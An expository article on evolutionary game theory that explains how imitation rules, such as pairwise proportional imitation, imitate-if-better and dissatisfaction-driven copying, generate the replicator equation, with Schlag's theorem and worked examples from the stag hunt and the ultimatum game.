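# Imitation rules and the replicator dynamics

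## How can copying produce the replicator equation?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads through large populations whose members interact repeatedly. John Maynard Smith and other biologists started it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict. Economists later adopted it as an alternative to ordinary game theory, which assumes that players understand their game completely and predict one another correctly. In an evolutionary model, people instead follow simple rules. One of the simplest is imitation, which means looking at what somebody else is doing and copying it if it seems to work better.

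The replicator equation, the best known in the field, originally described natural selection, in which successful strategies spread because their users have more offspring. A population of imitators can follow exactly the same equation without births or deaths if they copy in a particular way.

### Strategies, payoffs and revision

The setting is a very large population in which everybody uses one of several strategies. A strategy is an action or way of behaving that others can copy. The members might be commuters choosing routes or firms choosing technologies. The share of strategy i, written x_i, is the fraction of the population using it, so the shares add up to 1.

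A strategy's payoff usually depends on what everyone else is doing. Its expected payoff, π_i, is the average it earns in the current population, and a realised payoff is what one user of the strategy earned on one occasion. If people meet in random pairs to play a game, the expected payoff is an average over all the partners a user might meet, weighted by each strategy's share of the population, while the realised payoff comes from the one partner the user met.

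*Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) assumes that people reconsider their strategies only occasionally (inertia) and that, when they do, they respond to current conditions without forecasting (myopia). The assumptions support each other, because a strategy that does well today will probably still do well tomorrow if most people are slow to change.

What people do when they reconsider is the business of a revision protocol, a rule giving the rate at which users of one strategy switch to another. Write ρ_ij for the rate at which users of strategy i switch to strategy j. In a population of N people, N × x_i of them use strategy i, and during a short time dt about N × x_i × ρ_ij × dt of those switch to j. Add up everyone who arrives at strategy i, subtract everyone who leaves it, divide by N and by dt, and the result is

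dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij

This equation is called the mean dynamic of the protocol. It gives the expected change in shares in a very large population as inflow minus outflow, and it works for any revision protocol, whether or not people copy.

### The equation and its biological origin

The replicator equation is

dx_i/dt = x_i(π_i − π̄)

where π̄ = Σ_j x_j π_j is the average payoff in the population. Dividing both sides by x_i gives the growth rate of the share, which equals the strategy's expected payoff minus the average. Strategies that beat the average spread, and the others shrink.

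Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the replicator equation from reproduction. In their model, each organism uses one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring, and a strategy's payoff is the rate at which its users multiply. The number of users of strategy i grows at rate π_i, and the population grows at the average rate π̄. The strategy's share is its number of users divided by the population, so the share grows at the difference between the two rates, π_i − π̄. Taylor and Jonker mentioned that individuals might instead switch to strategies that are doing well, but their derivation uses only births and deaths.

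That foundation is awkward for a theory of people, because people usually survive their bad decisions. Two later papers derived the equation from imitation instead. In *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, Helbing (1992) modelled how people change their behaviour when they meet, and found the replicator equation as a special case. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) looked for the best rule for someone who has very little memory and can see how one other person did. The replicator equation describes what happens when everybody uses that rule.

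### From copying to the equation

Both derivations run on pairwise proportional imitation. Somebody who uses strategy i observes one other person at random. That person uses strategy j with probability x_j. If the other person earned no more, the observer changes nothing. If the other person earned more, the observer copies with a probability proportional to the gap. As a switch rate, this is

ρ_ij = x_j [π_j − π_i]₊

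where the positive part [z]₊ equals z when z is above zero and equals zero otherwise. For the moment, suppose that people compare expected payoffs. Putting the switch rate into the mean dynamic gives

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j x_i [π_i − π_j]₊ − x_i Σ_j x_j [π_j − π_i]₊

The inflow and the outflow both contain the product x_i x_j, because a switch in either direction requires a user of i and a user of j to come together. Collecting the terms gives

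dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j ([π_i − π_j]₊ − [π_j − π_i]₊)

At most one of the two positive parts differs from zero. If strategy i earns 2 more than strategy j, the bracket is 2 − 0 = 2. If it earns 2 less, the bracket is 0 − 2 = −2. Either way the bracket equals the plain difference π_i − π_j, which is the step on which Helbing's derivation turns. So

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j (π_i − π_j)

The shares add up to 1, so the π_i part of the sum is π_i, and the π_j part is the population average, π̄. This gives x_i(π_i − π̄), the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

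Each person in this population compares two numbers and doesn't need to know the average payoff. The average appears only when we add up everyone's comparisons.

The switch rate includes the factor x_j because people observe other people. If they instead picked a strategy from a list, and still switched at a rate proportional to the gap, the factor would disappear and the mean dynamic would become a different equation, the Smith dynamic. Sandholm compares the two in rock-paper-scissors. The shares circle around the equal mix of the three strategies without ever reaching it under the replicator equation, but settle there under the Smith dynamic.

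The derivation does not fix the speed of copying. If the probability of copying is c times the payoff gap, the right-hand side of the replicator equation is multiplied by c, which changes how fast the shares move but not the path they follow. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the largest possible payoff gap limits c. Schlag assumes that all payoffs lie between a known minimum and maximum, and sets c to 1 divided by the difference between them. If everybody revises once per round, the share of strategy i then changes by c × x_i(π_i − π̄) each round. This round-by-round version usually behaves like the continuous one, but not always. Taylor and Jonker, using a slightly different version for separate generations, gave a three-strategy game in which a disturbed population returns to the equal mix under the continuous equation but can overshoot and spiral away under their step-by-step version.

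### The stag hunt example

Two hunters each choose between hunting stag (strategy A) and hunting hare (strategy B). A stag hunt succeeds only if both take part, while a hare hunter always catches a hare. A earns 4 against A and 0 against B, and B earns 3 against either.

Write x for the share using A. An A user meets another A user with probability x, so A earns 4x on average, and B earns 3. With only two strategies the replicator equation takes a shorter form, which Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, state for all such games: the share of A changes at rate x(1 − x) times the difference between the two expected payoffs. Here that is

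dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

A grows only when 4x is more than 3, which means more than three quarters of the population already hunt stag. In general, the threshold is the hare payoff divided by the stag payoff (Sandholm 2007, *Evolutionary Game Theory*).

Payoffs run from 0 to 4, so the copying rate c is 1/4. When 80% of the population use A, the expected payoffs are 3.2 and 3, and the share of A rises by 0.16 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.008 in a round. Other starting points give the following:

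| Share using A | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | Change in A's share per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 3 | −0.0585 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 3 | −0.0625 |
| 0.70 | 2.80 | 3 | −0.0105 |
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 3.20 | 3 | +0.0080 |
| 0.90 | 3.60 | 3 | +0.0135 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 3 | +0.0024 |

Change is slow near the dividing line, where the payoffs are almost equal. It is also slow near the ends, where almost everybody already does the same thing, so an observer rarely sees anything different. A population that starts at 0.80 passes 0.99 after 20 rounds.

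These figures use expected payoffs, which hunters never see. When the share of A is 0.80, an A user's expected payoff is 3.2, but each A user actually earns either 4 or 0. Suppose instead that hunters compare realised payoffs, each observing somebody at random after the hunt. One A user in five met a B user and earned nothing. If such an A user observes a B user, the gap is 3 and the probability of copying is 3/4, so the flow out of A is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.024. A B user who observes a successful A user sees a gap of 1 and copies with probability 1/4, so the flow into A is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.032. The difference is 0.008, the same as with expected payoffs. Seven times as many people switch, many of them to the strategy with the lower expected payoff, but the share of A changes by the same amount because the probability of copying is proportional to the gap, which makes lucky and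 unlucky results average out.

In some games, though, whether the population changes at all depends on which of the two kinds of payoff imitators compare. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) describes a majority-vote game in which everyone's mean payoff is the same, although the payoffs on any one occasion differ. Imitators who compared mean payoffs would never switch, so the population would stay wherever it began.

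### What the equation leaves out

The replicator equation leaves out chance, which affects real populations. A 1970 theorem by the mathematician Thomas Kurtz, which Sandholm applies to games, justifies this omission for large populations. For any fixed period and margin of error, the probability that the actual shares stay within that margin of the equation's path throughout the period approaches 1 as the population grows. In the stag hunt at a share of 0.80, a million hunters gain 8,000 A users in an average round, give or take a few hundred. Ten hunters gain only 0.08 of an A user on average, while roughly one hunter switches either way every two rounds. A group that small can easily fall below three quarters by chance and end up hunting hare. Finite populations need different tools, such as the probability that a single newcomer's strategy takes over. Even for a large population, the theorem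 covers only a fixed period, and over a long enough time chance can move the shares to values the equation would never reach.

Helbing adds that the equation can fail as a description of the average too, once the possible outcomes have spread far enough apart. For example, pedestrians walking towards each other avoid a collision if both pass on the right or both pass on the left. If crowds start evenly divided, the average share on each side over many crowds remains one half, because the two sides are equally good. But when people copy whatever works, each crowd tends to settle on one side, so hardly any single crowd remains evenly divided.

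Copying also cannot introduce new strategies. If x_i is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so x_i stays zero however well strategy i would do, because there is nobody using it to copy. A population of hare hunters, for example, keeps hunting hare. To let new strategies appear, Helbing includes a separate term for spontaneous switches through trial and error, which corresponds to mutation in biology.

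The derivation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to observe everyone else, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose that the game and the copying probabilities stay the same, but each hunter observes only the partner from the hunt just finished. Two A users have both earned 4 and two B users have both earned 3, so neither pair has any reason to change. In a mixed pair the A user has earned 0 and the B user 3, so only the A user ever switches. When A's share is 0.80, it now falls by 0.8 × 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.12 in a round, whereas it rose by 0.008 when people observed others at random. It falls at every share between 0 and 1, including those at which A earns more than B on average.

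In *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) study a milder departure, in which people mostly observe users of strategies similar to their own. For example, a commuter who drives may compare routes with other drivers and seldom ask anyone who takes the train. A strategy that earns more than the population average can then lose ground because users of similar strategies earn even more. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that, in the long run, a strategy that always earns less than some other strategy still dies out. They also prove that if every strategy is in use at the start and the shares settle down, they do so at a point where nobody could gain by switching alone. The similarity between strategies affects how long this takes.

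## Why copy in proportion to the payoff gap?

Pairwise proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation, but a more obvious rule is to copy another person whenever they earn more. This rule, imitate-if-better, involves no arithmetic or randomness, and several economists had built models on it before Schlag's work.

The weakness of copying anyone who earned more is that the person may have chosen better or may just have been lucky, and a single observation isn't enough to tell which. Schlag's argument for the proportional rule, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998, starts from this problem.

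### A population that knows very little

The model has a finite population of at least two people. In every round, each person picks one strategy, such as a technology or a restaurant, from the same list. Each strategy gives a random payoff with fixed probabilities, like a slot machine. Payoffs are drawn independently for each person, and for now they do not depend on what other people choose. People don't know the probabilities, only the lowest and highest possible payoffs.

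After each round, everyone observes one other person's strategy and payoff. Schlag allows any symmetric pattern of observation, meaning that Ann is as likely to observe Bob as Bob is to observe Ann. For example, people can observe someone at random or a nearest neighbour on a circle, but they can't all observe the same celebrity. People then forget all earlier rounds, so they choose their next strategy knowing only their own strategy and payoff and those of the person they observed.

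Nobody can work out the best strategy from that, so Schlag looks for rules that do no harm in any circumstances. In his test, a newcomer replaces a random member of the population and takes over that member's latest strategy. A rule is improving if following it gives the newcomer an expected payoff at least as high as keeping that strategy, whatever the payoff probabilities are and whatever strategies the others use.

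Because the expectation covers every position the newcomer might inherit, an improving rule can still lead someone who already has the best strategy to switch and lose by it. The rule ensures only that people with worse strategies gain at least as much in total as such people lose. Schlag shows that this definition amounts to requiring that the population's average expected payoff never fall from one round to the next when everyone follows the rule.

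Two rules meet the condition but are useless because they leave the average unchanged. One is never to switch. The other is always to adopt the observed strategy. Under symmetric observation, each strategy then gains as many users as it loses, on average. It is harder to find a rule that sometimes raises the average and never lowers it.

### When copying every better result goes wrong

Suppose that a safe strategy always pays 3. A risky strategy pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is 4. Payoffs run from 0 to 10, which means that people who use the proportional rule copy with a probability of one tenth of the gap. When a user of one strategy observes a user of the other, four things can happen:

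| Observer | Observed person | Probability of this result | Imitate-if-better | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, earned 3 | Risky, earned 10 | 0.4 | copies | copies with probability 0.7 |
| Safe, earned 3 | Risky, earned 0 | 0.6 | stays | stays |
| Risky, earned 10 | Safe, earned 3 | 0.4 | stays | stays |
| Risky, earned 0 | Safe, earned 3 | 0.6 | copies | copies with probability 0.3 |

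Under imitate-if-better, a safe user who observes a risky user switches with probability 0.4, and a risky user who observes a safe user switches with probability 0.6, so the population drifts towards the safe strategy, which has the lower average payoff. The proportional rule multiplies each probability by the payoff gap, giving 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the population drifts towards the risky strategy.

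In a very large population that starts evenly divided and whose members observe each other at random, imitate-if-better cuts the share of the risky strategy from 50% to 45% in the first round and to below 1% after about 22 rounds. The proportional rule is slower but moves the share in the right direction, raising it to 52.5% in the first round and above 99% after about 45 rounds.

Imitate-if-better fails here because it ignores the size of the payoff gap. The risky strategy loses six comparisons in ten by 3 and wins the other four by 7. With these payoffs, the rule goes wrong whenever the probability of earning 10 is between 0.3 and 0.5, because the risky strategy then has the higher expected payoff but loses most comparisons.

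Schlag shows that imitate-if-better does no harm when all strategies are subject to the same random shocks, as when two crops differ in their usual yield but vary equally with the weather on each farm. The case for copying in proportion depends entirely on people having to judge strategies by single results. If they could see expected payoffs instead, imitate-if-better would be the best rule, since switching to a higher expected payoff is always a gain.

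### Schlag's theorem

Write s_ij(x, y) for the probability that a user of strategy i who earned x switches to strategy j after observing a user of j who earned y. Schlag's theorem states that a rule is improving if and only if people switch only to strategies they have just observed and, for every pair of strategies and every pair of payoffs,

s_ij(x, y) − s_ji(y, x) = c_ij (y − x)

The number c_ij equals c_ji and lies between zero and 1/(highest payoff − lowest payoff). If a user of i and a user of j observe each other, the left-hand side is the probability that the user of i switches to j, minus the probability that the user of j switches to i. This net switching probability must be proportional to the payoff gap.

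An improving rule never switches to an unobserved strategy, even after a terrible result. Suppose that somebody earns the lowest possible payoff and observes another user of the same strategy who also earned the lowest payoff. Both may have been unlucky with a good strategy, while every other strategy on the list always yields the minimum. Switching would then be a mistake, and an improving rule has to work in that case too.

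The reason for the proportionality is easiest to see with the safe and risky strategies. Let the probability of earning 10 vary. At 0.3 the risky strategy has an expected payoff of 3, the same as the safe one. Above 0.3 an improving rule must not produce a net flow towards the safe strategy, and below 0.3 it must not produce a net flow towards the risky one. Now write g(10) for the net switching probability towards the risky strategy when it has paid 10, and g(0) for the same thing when it has paid nothing. If p is the probability of earning 10, the expected net flow is

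p × g(10) + (1 − p) × g(0)

This is linear in p, so it cannot jump across zero and must equal zero at p = 0.3, which gives 0.3 × g(10) = −0.7 × g(0). The two net switching probabilities are therefore in the ratio 7 to −3, the same as the two payoff gaps, whereas under imitate-if-better the ratio is 1 to −1. Schlag's proof uses the same argument for any safe payoff and any gamble with one outcome above it and one below.

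Conversely, if net switching is proportional to the gap between realised payoffs, its expected value is proportional to the gap between expected payoffs, because the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations. This generalises the averaging-out in the stag hunt.

The upper limit on c_ij is also why payoffs must have known limits. If gaps could be arbitrarily large, c_ij would have to be zero, and no improving rule could raise the average payoff.

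In practice, people may misjudge the limits. If they believe that payoffs could reach 100 when the true maximum is 10, they copy with a probability of one hundredth of the gap, and the population learns ten times more slowly. Believing in too narrow a range is worse, because people then behave much like those who imitate if better. Suppose they think payoffs span only 4 points. They divide every gap by 4 and treat anything above 1 as certainty, so they always copy a result that is 7 better and copy a result that is 3 better with probability 0.75. The flow to the risky strategy is then 0.4 and the flow to the safe one is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the population again moves in the wrong direction.

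### The best of the improving rules

Many rules satisfy the theorem, and Schlag ranks them by how quickly they raise the average payoff. When users of i and j meet, the expected gain is c_ij(π_j − π_i)². The gap is squared because a larger gap causes more net switching and also makes each switch worth more. Only c_ij depends on the rule, so the best rules have the largest c_ij that the theorem allows.

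The theorem still leaves a choice of rule, because it fixes only the difference between two switching probabilities. In the example, any pair of probabilities that differ by 0.10 in favour of the risky strategy gives the same expected gain as 0.28 and 0.18. One of the best rules ignores the other person's payoff. Schlag chooses pairwise proportional imitation because it is the only one of the best rules under which nobody ever copies a worse result. It also involves the least switching and gives the smallest variance in the next round's average payoff. The choice does not depend on the size of the population.

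These last properties are attractive, but they matter less than the theorem, which shows that any rule without proportional net switching will lower average payoffs in some situation. The properties express a preference for caution among rules that are equally good on average. A single best rule also depends on people observing only one other person at a time. Schlag reports that once they observe two, no rule outperforms all other improving rules.

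*Absolutely expedient imitative behavior* (Morales, 2003) uses a more demanding standard than Schlag's. Schlag averages over all the positions a newcomer could take in the population, while Morales requires a single person's expected payoff to rise in every decision problem, whatever strategies the others are using. The rules that meet this standard are also based on proportional copying.

### Large populations and competing rules

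In a large population whose members observe each other at random and use the best proportional rule, nearly everybody eventually uses the best strategy that was present at the start. Schlag proved that the shares stay close to the round-by-round replicator equation, but his proof covers only a fixed number of rounds, just as Kurtz's theorem covers only a fixed period.

A small population can get stuck with the worse strategy even under an improving rule. Suppose two people, one using the safe strategy and one the risky strategy, observe each other after every round. With probability 0.28 the safe user switches, and both then use the risky strategy. With probability 0.18 the risky user switches, and then neither has anyone to copy the risky strategy from. Otherwise neither switches, and they play another round. They end up with the risky strategy 61% of the time and the safe one 39% of the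 time, which raises their average expected payoff from 3.5 to about 3.61. Under imitate-if-better, both use the same strategy after one round. It is the safe one 60% of the time, and the average falls to 3.4.

So far everyone has used the same rule. *On the Evolution of Imitative Behavior* (Björnerstedt and Schlag, 1996) lets different rules compete in a population that chooses between two strategies. People revise their strategies often but their rules only occasionally, and a rule spreads when its users earn more than average.

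Suppose that everyone uses imitate-if-better, except for a few newcomers who always choose the risky strategy, whatever they observe. The imitators drift to the safe strategy and earn 3, while the newcomers earn 4, so the newcomers' rule spreads. That rule would be foolish with other payoffs, but here it can displace imitate-if-better. If the imitators use the proportional rule instead, most of them find the risky strategy before the newcomers become numerous. After that, both groups earn about the same.

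Björnerstedt and Schlag find that this holds for all improving rules that actually raise payoffs, whatever the payoffs of the two strategies. They call such rules neutrally stable, meaning that a rare alternative cannot drive them out but may survive alongside them. The result explains how people could end up with proportional net switching even if no one has calculated its advantages. It does not single out the fastest such rule or the most cautious one.

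### Memory, experience and differences between people

The case for the proportional rule depends heavily on the assumption that people forget everything. Someone who remembered 100 results of the risky strategy would have about a 97% chance of seeing an average above 3, and could then choose that strategy for good. Schlag regards the proportional rule as a useful benchmark for such people while they are still collecting information.

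Memory can also change the outcome of imitation in games. When people's interests partly conflict, imitation models usually predict excessive competition, as everyone tries to get ahead of the others. Bergin and Bernhardt find that players who copy whatever has the best average record over a long memory settle on cooperation, earning the highest payoff they can all get by acting alike.

In *Social Learning between Groups* (2022), Schlag studies newcomers who observe members of an experienced group that is more likely to be using the better strategy. Every improving rule still raises the newcomers' average payoff, but pairwise proportional imitation is no longer the best of them, because newcomers who use it switch too seldom. They do better with the reverse rule, under which they always copy an experienced person who earned more, and also copy one who earned less, except with a probability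 proportional to the shortfall.

In the safe and risky example, a newcomer using the reversed rule switches from safe to risky with probability 0.82 after observing a risky user, and from risky to safe with probability 0.72 after observing a safe user. The difference is 0.10, the same as under the more cautious rule, where the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.18. Among equally experienced people, the extra switches in the two directions cancel out. But if all the experienced people use the risky strategy, newcomers see only that strategy, and 82% of those using the safe one switch in a round instead of 28%. Caution, which was the tie-breaker among equals, is then a drawback. Experienced people should never copy a newcomer, because one lucky result is too little evidence.

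The theorem also assumes that the same strategy is best for everybody. Hedlund and Oyarzun (2016), in *Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, drop this assumption, with Kenyan maize farmers in mind. Hybrid maize may be highly profitable for a farmer near a good road but a poor choice for one in a remote area, where seed and fertiliser cost much more. Their model has two types of people, each with a different best strategy. Everyone also gets a hint, correct on average, about how much better or worse they would do than the person they observe.

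Learning still goes wrong. If one type is much more numerous or has much more at stake, everybody ends up with that type's best strategy. If the types are more evenly balanced, some members of each end up with the wrong strategy. This happens because people see popular strategies more often. Among identical people, this speeds up learning because the best strategy becomes popular, but here people keep seeing a strategy that suits the other type. When members of one type mostly observe their own kind, more of them find their best strategy, but fewer members of the other type find theirs.

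In *Social learning under heterogeneous preferences*, a master's thesis that Schlag supervised, Ertner (2022) proves that no rule can be improving in such a population unless it leaves payoffs unchanged in Schlag's original model. Suppose that two types of diner prefer different restaurants, and that each already goes to the right one. Any switch makes somebody worse off. Yet a diner who has a bad meal and reads a stranger's glowing review of the other restaurant has the same information that should sometimes prompt a switch when everyone's tastes agree. If both types prefer the same restaurant, even by different margins, the best rules from Schlag's model still bring everyone there.

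### When payoffs depend on other people

Schlag extends the argument from slot machines to games between two populations, such as buyers and sellers. Each seller meets a random buyer, earns a payoff that depends on what both of them do, and then observes another seller. As long as the buyers keep behaving the same way, each selling strategy has fixed payoff probabilities, so the sellers face the original problem and the same rule is best. If both populations are large and use this rule, each follows a replicator equation in which the current shares of strategies in the other population determine the payoffs.

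The guarantee of higher payoffs is weaker here because it assumes that the other side's behavior stays fixed. In *Learning by Imitation when Playing the Field*, Ania (2000) notes that it does not cover buyers and sellers who learn at the same time, or games played within a single population. Ania proves that when everyone's payoff depends on everyone else's strategy, no useful improving rule exists, even if people can see what everybody did and earned. The only improving rules are those under which people switch only after earning the lowest possible payoff.

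The proof considers any rule under which somebody who earned more than the minimum sometimes switches. For any such rule, some game produces exactly the payoffs people have just seen but makes that switch lead to the minimum, because past results put no limits on what happens in a combination of strategies that nobody has tried. The impossibility arises because the rule must succeed in every conceivable game, and Ania shows that a narrower requirement can be met. When identical firms compete on price and customers all buy from the cheapest, firms that copy the price of the most profitable firm never lower the industry's average expected profit.

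In the stag hunt, proportional imitation can lower the average payoff. When half the population hunts stag, the average is 2.5. After one round of imitation, the share of stag hunters falls to 43.75% and the average to about 2.45. Everyone who switched from stag to hare gained, given what the others were doing at the time, but each switch also left the remaining stag hunters with one fewer partner. The average keeps falling until the share of stag hunters reaches 37.5%, then rises towards 3.

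Imitate-if-better can do better in this game. A hare hunter who observes a random stag hunter switches if that hunter found a partner, and a stag hunter who observes a hare hunter switches after failing to find one. Stag hunting therefore spreads whenever more than half the population already does it, even though hare hunting has the higher expected payoff until that share passes three quarters. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, shows that, in general, this rule can let strategies with lower expected payoffs spread, and that the shares can stay constant where people could still gain by switching, as they do here at one half. A strategy that always earns less than another still dies out under the rule, and a population still returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance if anyone who deviated from it alone would lose.

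A large population that starts with 60% stag hunters thus ends up hunting only stag under the "imitate if better" rule, and everyone earns 4. If people instead copy in proportion to the payoff gap, they all end up hunting hare and earn 3.

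## Can people generate the replicator equation by looking at only one payoff?

Pairwise proportional imitation requires the observer to know both their own payoff and the other person's, but people often know only one. A diner knows how good their own meal was and can see which restaurants are busy, but can't taste what strangers are eating. A new firm can read about its rivals' profits before it has made any itself. Schlag's theorem also allows rules that use only the observer's own payoff, which would suit the diner, and rules that use only the other person's, which would suit the firm.

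### Two rules that use one payoff

Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, people look only at their own payoff. Users of strategy i give it up at rate K − π_i, where K is a number at least as high as any payoff. They then copy a random person, whatever that person earned. The switch rate is

ρ_ij = x_j (K − π_i)

Users of each strategy j give up at rate K − π_j, and a fraction x_i of them copy a user of strategy i. Adding over all strategies, the inflow to strategy i is x_i(K − π̄). The outflow is x_i(K − π_i). (Both figures include people who give up strategy i and then happen to copy another user of it, but they cancel.) The mean dynamic is therefore

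dx_i/dt = x_i(K − π̄) − x_i(K − π_i) = x_i(π_i − π̄)

which is the replicator equation. People copy each strategy in proportion to its popularity, so a successful strategy spreads only because fewer of its users leave.

Under imitation of success, people look only at the other person's payoff. They observe a random person and copy at a rate proportional to what that person earned, so that

ρ_ij = x_j π_j

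Payoffs serve as copying rates here, so they must not be negative, which can be ensured by subtracting the lowest possible payoff from all of them. Everyone observes a user of strategy i with probability x_i and copies at rate π_i, so the inflow is x_i π_i. Users of strategy i copy the people they observe at an average rate of π̄, so the outflow is x_i π̄. The difference is again x_i(π_i − π̄). This time everyone copies at the same average rate regardless of their own payoff, and a successful strategy spreads because it attracts more people.

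Björnerstedt and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, used a variant of the dissatisfaction rule. Schlag shows that, among the best improving rules, it is the only one that ignores the other person's payoff.

In the stag hunt, let K be 4, the highest payoff, and let the copying rate c be 1/4 as before. Suppose 80% of hunters use A. The table gives the probability that a user of one strategy switches after observing a user of the other, averaged over their possible results. The last column gives the number of switches per round among 1,000 hunters.

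| Rule | B user switches to A | A user switches to B | Difference | Switches per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 56 |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 72 |
| Imitation of success | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 248 |

For example, a B user always earns 3, so under the dissatisfaction rule they give up with probability (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. An A user gives up only after earning nothing, which happens one time in five. In an average round, 160 B users observe an A user and 160 A users observe a B user, so each rule adds 160 × 0.05 = 8 stag hunters.

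Imitation of success causes the most switching here because payoffs are near the top of their range, where few people are dissatisfied but almost anyone seems worth copying. When payoffs are low, the dissatisfaction rule causes more switching. In the choice between a certain 3 and a 40% chance of 10, the probabilities of switching away from each option are 0.7 and 0.6 under dissatisfaction, and 0.4 and 0.3 under imitation of success. In a small population, the extra switches make the shares more erratic.

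### Aspiration levels

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) explains how people could come to give up a strategy with a probability that falls linearly as their payoff rises. From time to time, each person compares their payoff with an aspiration level, a target drawn at random. They keep their strategy if the payoff reaches the target, and otherwise copy a random member of the population.

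Suppose the target is equally likely to fall anywhere between l and L. The chance that it exceeds a payoff π_i is then (L − π_i)/(L − l), the fraction of the range above π_i. This is the dissatisfaction rule with K equal to L, and the width of the range affects only the speed of the dynamics. For example, if targets run from 0 to 4, someone who earned 3 is dissatisfied a quarter of the time.

Gale and colleagues prefer to think of the target as fixed and the payoffs as varying. They note that this requires the payoffs of all strategies to vary to the same extent, but in the stag hunt only the stag hunters' payoffs vary. If everyone has a fixed target of 3.5, all hare hunters and the stag hunters who failed to find a partner are dissatisfied, and stag hunting spreads from any starting share above zero. If everyone has a fixed target of 2, only those stag hunters are dissatisfied, and stag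 hunting always declines.

A uniform distribution of targets between 0 and 4 mixes these two cases. A quarter of the targets are above 3 and push the population towards stag, while the rest push it towards hare. The two effects balance when 75% of the population hunts stag, which is the dividing line in the replicator equation. With any other distribution over the same range, the dividing line is the probability that a target falls below 3. If half of all targets were above 3, stag hunting would spread whenever more than half the population already hunted stag.

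The distribution matters less if people's luck has had time to average out. In *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994), everybody plays many games before reconsidering, so their satisfaction depends on their expected payoff plus a random personal shock. With two strategies, the one with the higher expected payoff never has the larger share of dissatisfied users, whatever the distribution of the shocks. The worse strategy therefore can't spread, though the distribution affects how fast the better one does.

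Suppose, for example, that targets still run from 0 to 4 but cluster around 2, with their likelihood falling in a straight line to zero at either end. Then 50% of users are dissatisfied with a strategy that pays 2 and 40.5% with one that pays 2.2, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. For payoffs of 3 and 3.2, the difference is only 4.5 points. With a uniform distribution, it is 5 points in both cases. If there are no shocks and everyone has the same target between the two payoffs, all users of the worse strategy give up when they reconsider and no users of the better one do.

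It also matters whether people who use different strategies have the same expectations. Marmet (2013), in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size*, describes a case in which targets rise with the payoff that people are used to. If everyone's target is equally likely to fall anywhere between half and one and a half times what their strategy currently pays, then half the users of every strategy are dissatisfied, whatever it pays, and on average the shares don't change. If the users of one strategy instead have targets between half and twice their payoff, two thirds of them are dissatisfied, and that strategy's share falls on average, however well it pays.

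### Why people might refuse money

Gale and colleagues developed their aspiration model to study the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. In the first experiments, however, the most common offer was half, and responders often refused small offers.

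In the model, a large population of proposers and another of responders divide a sum of 40. Proposers offer a whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. Each population follows its own replicator equation. When all 40 strategies are equally common at the start, the proposers end up offering 9.

Small offers die out first because many responders refuse them. After that, a responder who would refuse an offer of 4 earns the same as one who would accept it, because nobody offers 4. The responders who would refuse are no less satisfied than anyone else, so they have no reason to change, and enough of them remain to keep small offers unprofitable.

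This could be an artefact of letting small offers disappear, so Gale and colleagues had some people continually misread the game and pick a strategy at random. The result then depends on which side makes more of these errors. With an error rate of 1% among proposers, the final offer is 9 if the rate among responders is 10%, 7 if it is 1%, 3 if it is 0.1% and 1 if it is 0.01%. Errors among proposers keep small offers in circulation, which lowers the payoff of responders who refuse them, while errors among responders keep adding new refusers.

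Gale and colleagues argue that responders are likely to make more errors because people pay less attention when they have little at stake, and a responder facing small offers has very little to lose. When they made error rates depend on the stakes, the final offer was 9 in all 16 versions they ran.

The argument is better at explaining why refusals survive than at predicting a particular split. If all responders are initially willing to accept anything, offers stay at 1, and the final offer also depends on the pattern of errors. Gale and colleagues warn against attaching much importance to the figure of just over 20%. They also say that the copying model describes how bargaining customs develop in society better than it describes how people learn in a laboratory, where players generally can't see one another's strategies.

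### Dissatisfied people who do not copy

Dissatisfaction leads to the replicator equation only because people then copy someone. Suppose that dissatisfied hunters simply try the other strategy instead. A quarter of the hare hunters still give up in each round, as do the stag hunters who found no partner, a fraction 1 − x of them. The share of stag hunters now changes by

(1 − x)/4 − x(1 − x) = (1 − x)(1/4 − x)

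When the share of stag hunters is 0.80, it falls by 0.11 in a round, whereas it rises by 0.008 when dissatisfied people copy. Most disappointed stag hunters in the copying population observe another stag hunter and keep hunting stag, but here they all switch to hare. Unless everyone hunts stag at the start, the population settles at 25% stag hunters. At that point stag hunters earn 1 on average and hare hunters earn 3, and under any imitation rule in this section the population would keep changing. However, a population of only hare hunters can start hunting stag this way, which is impossible with copying alone.

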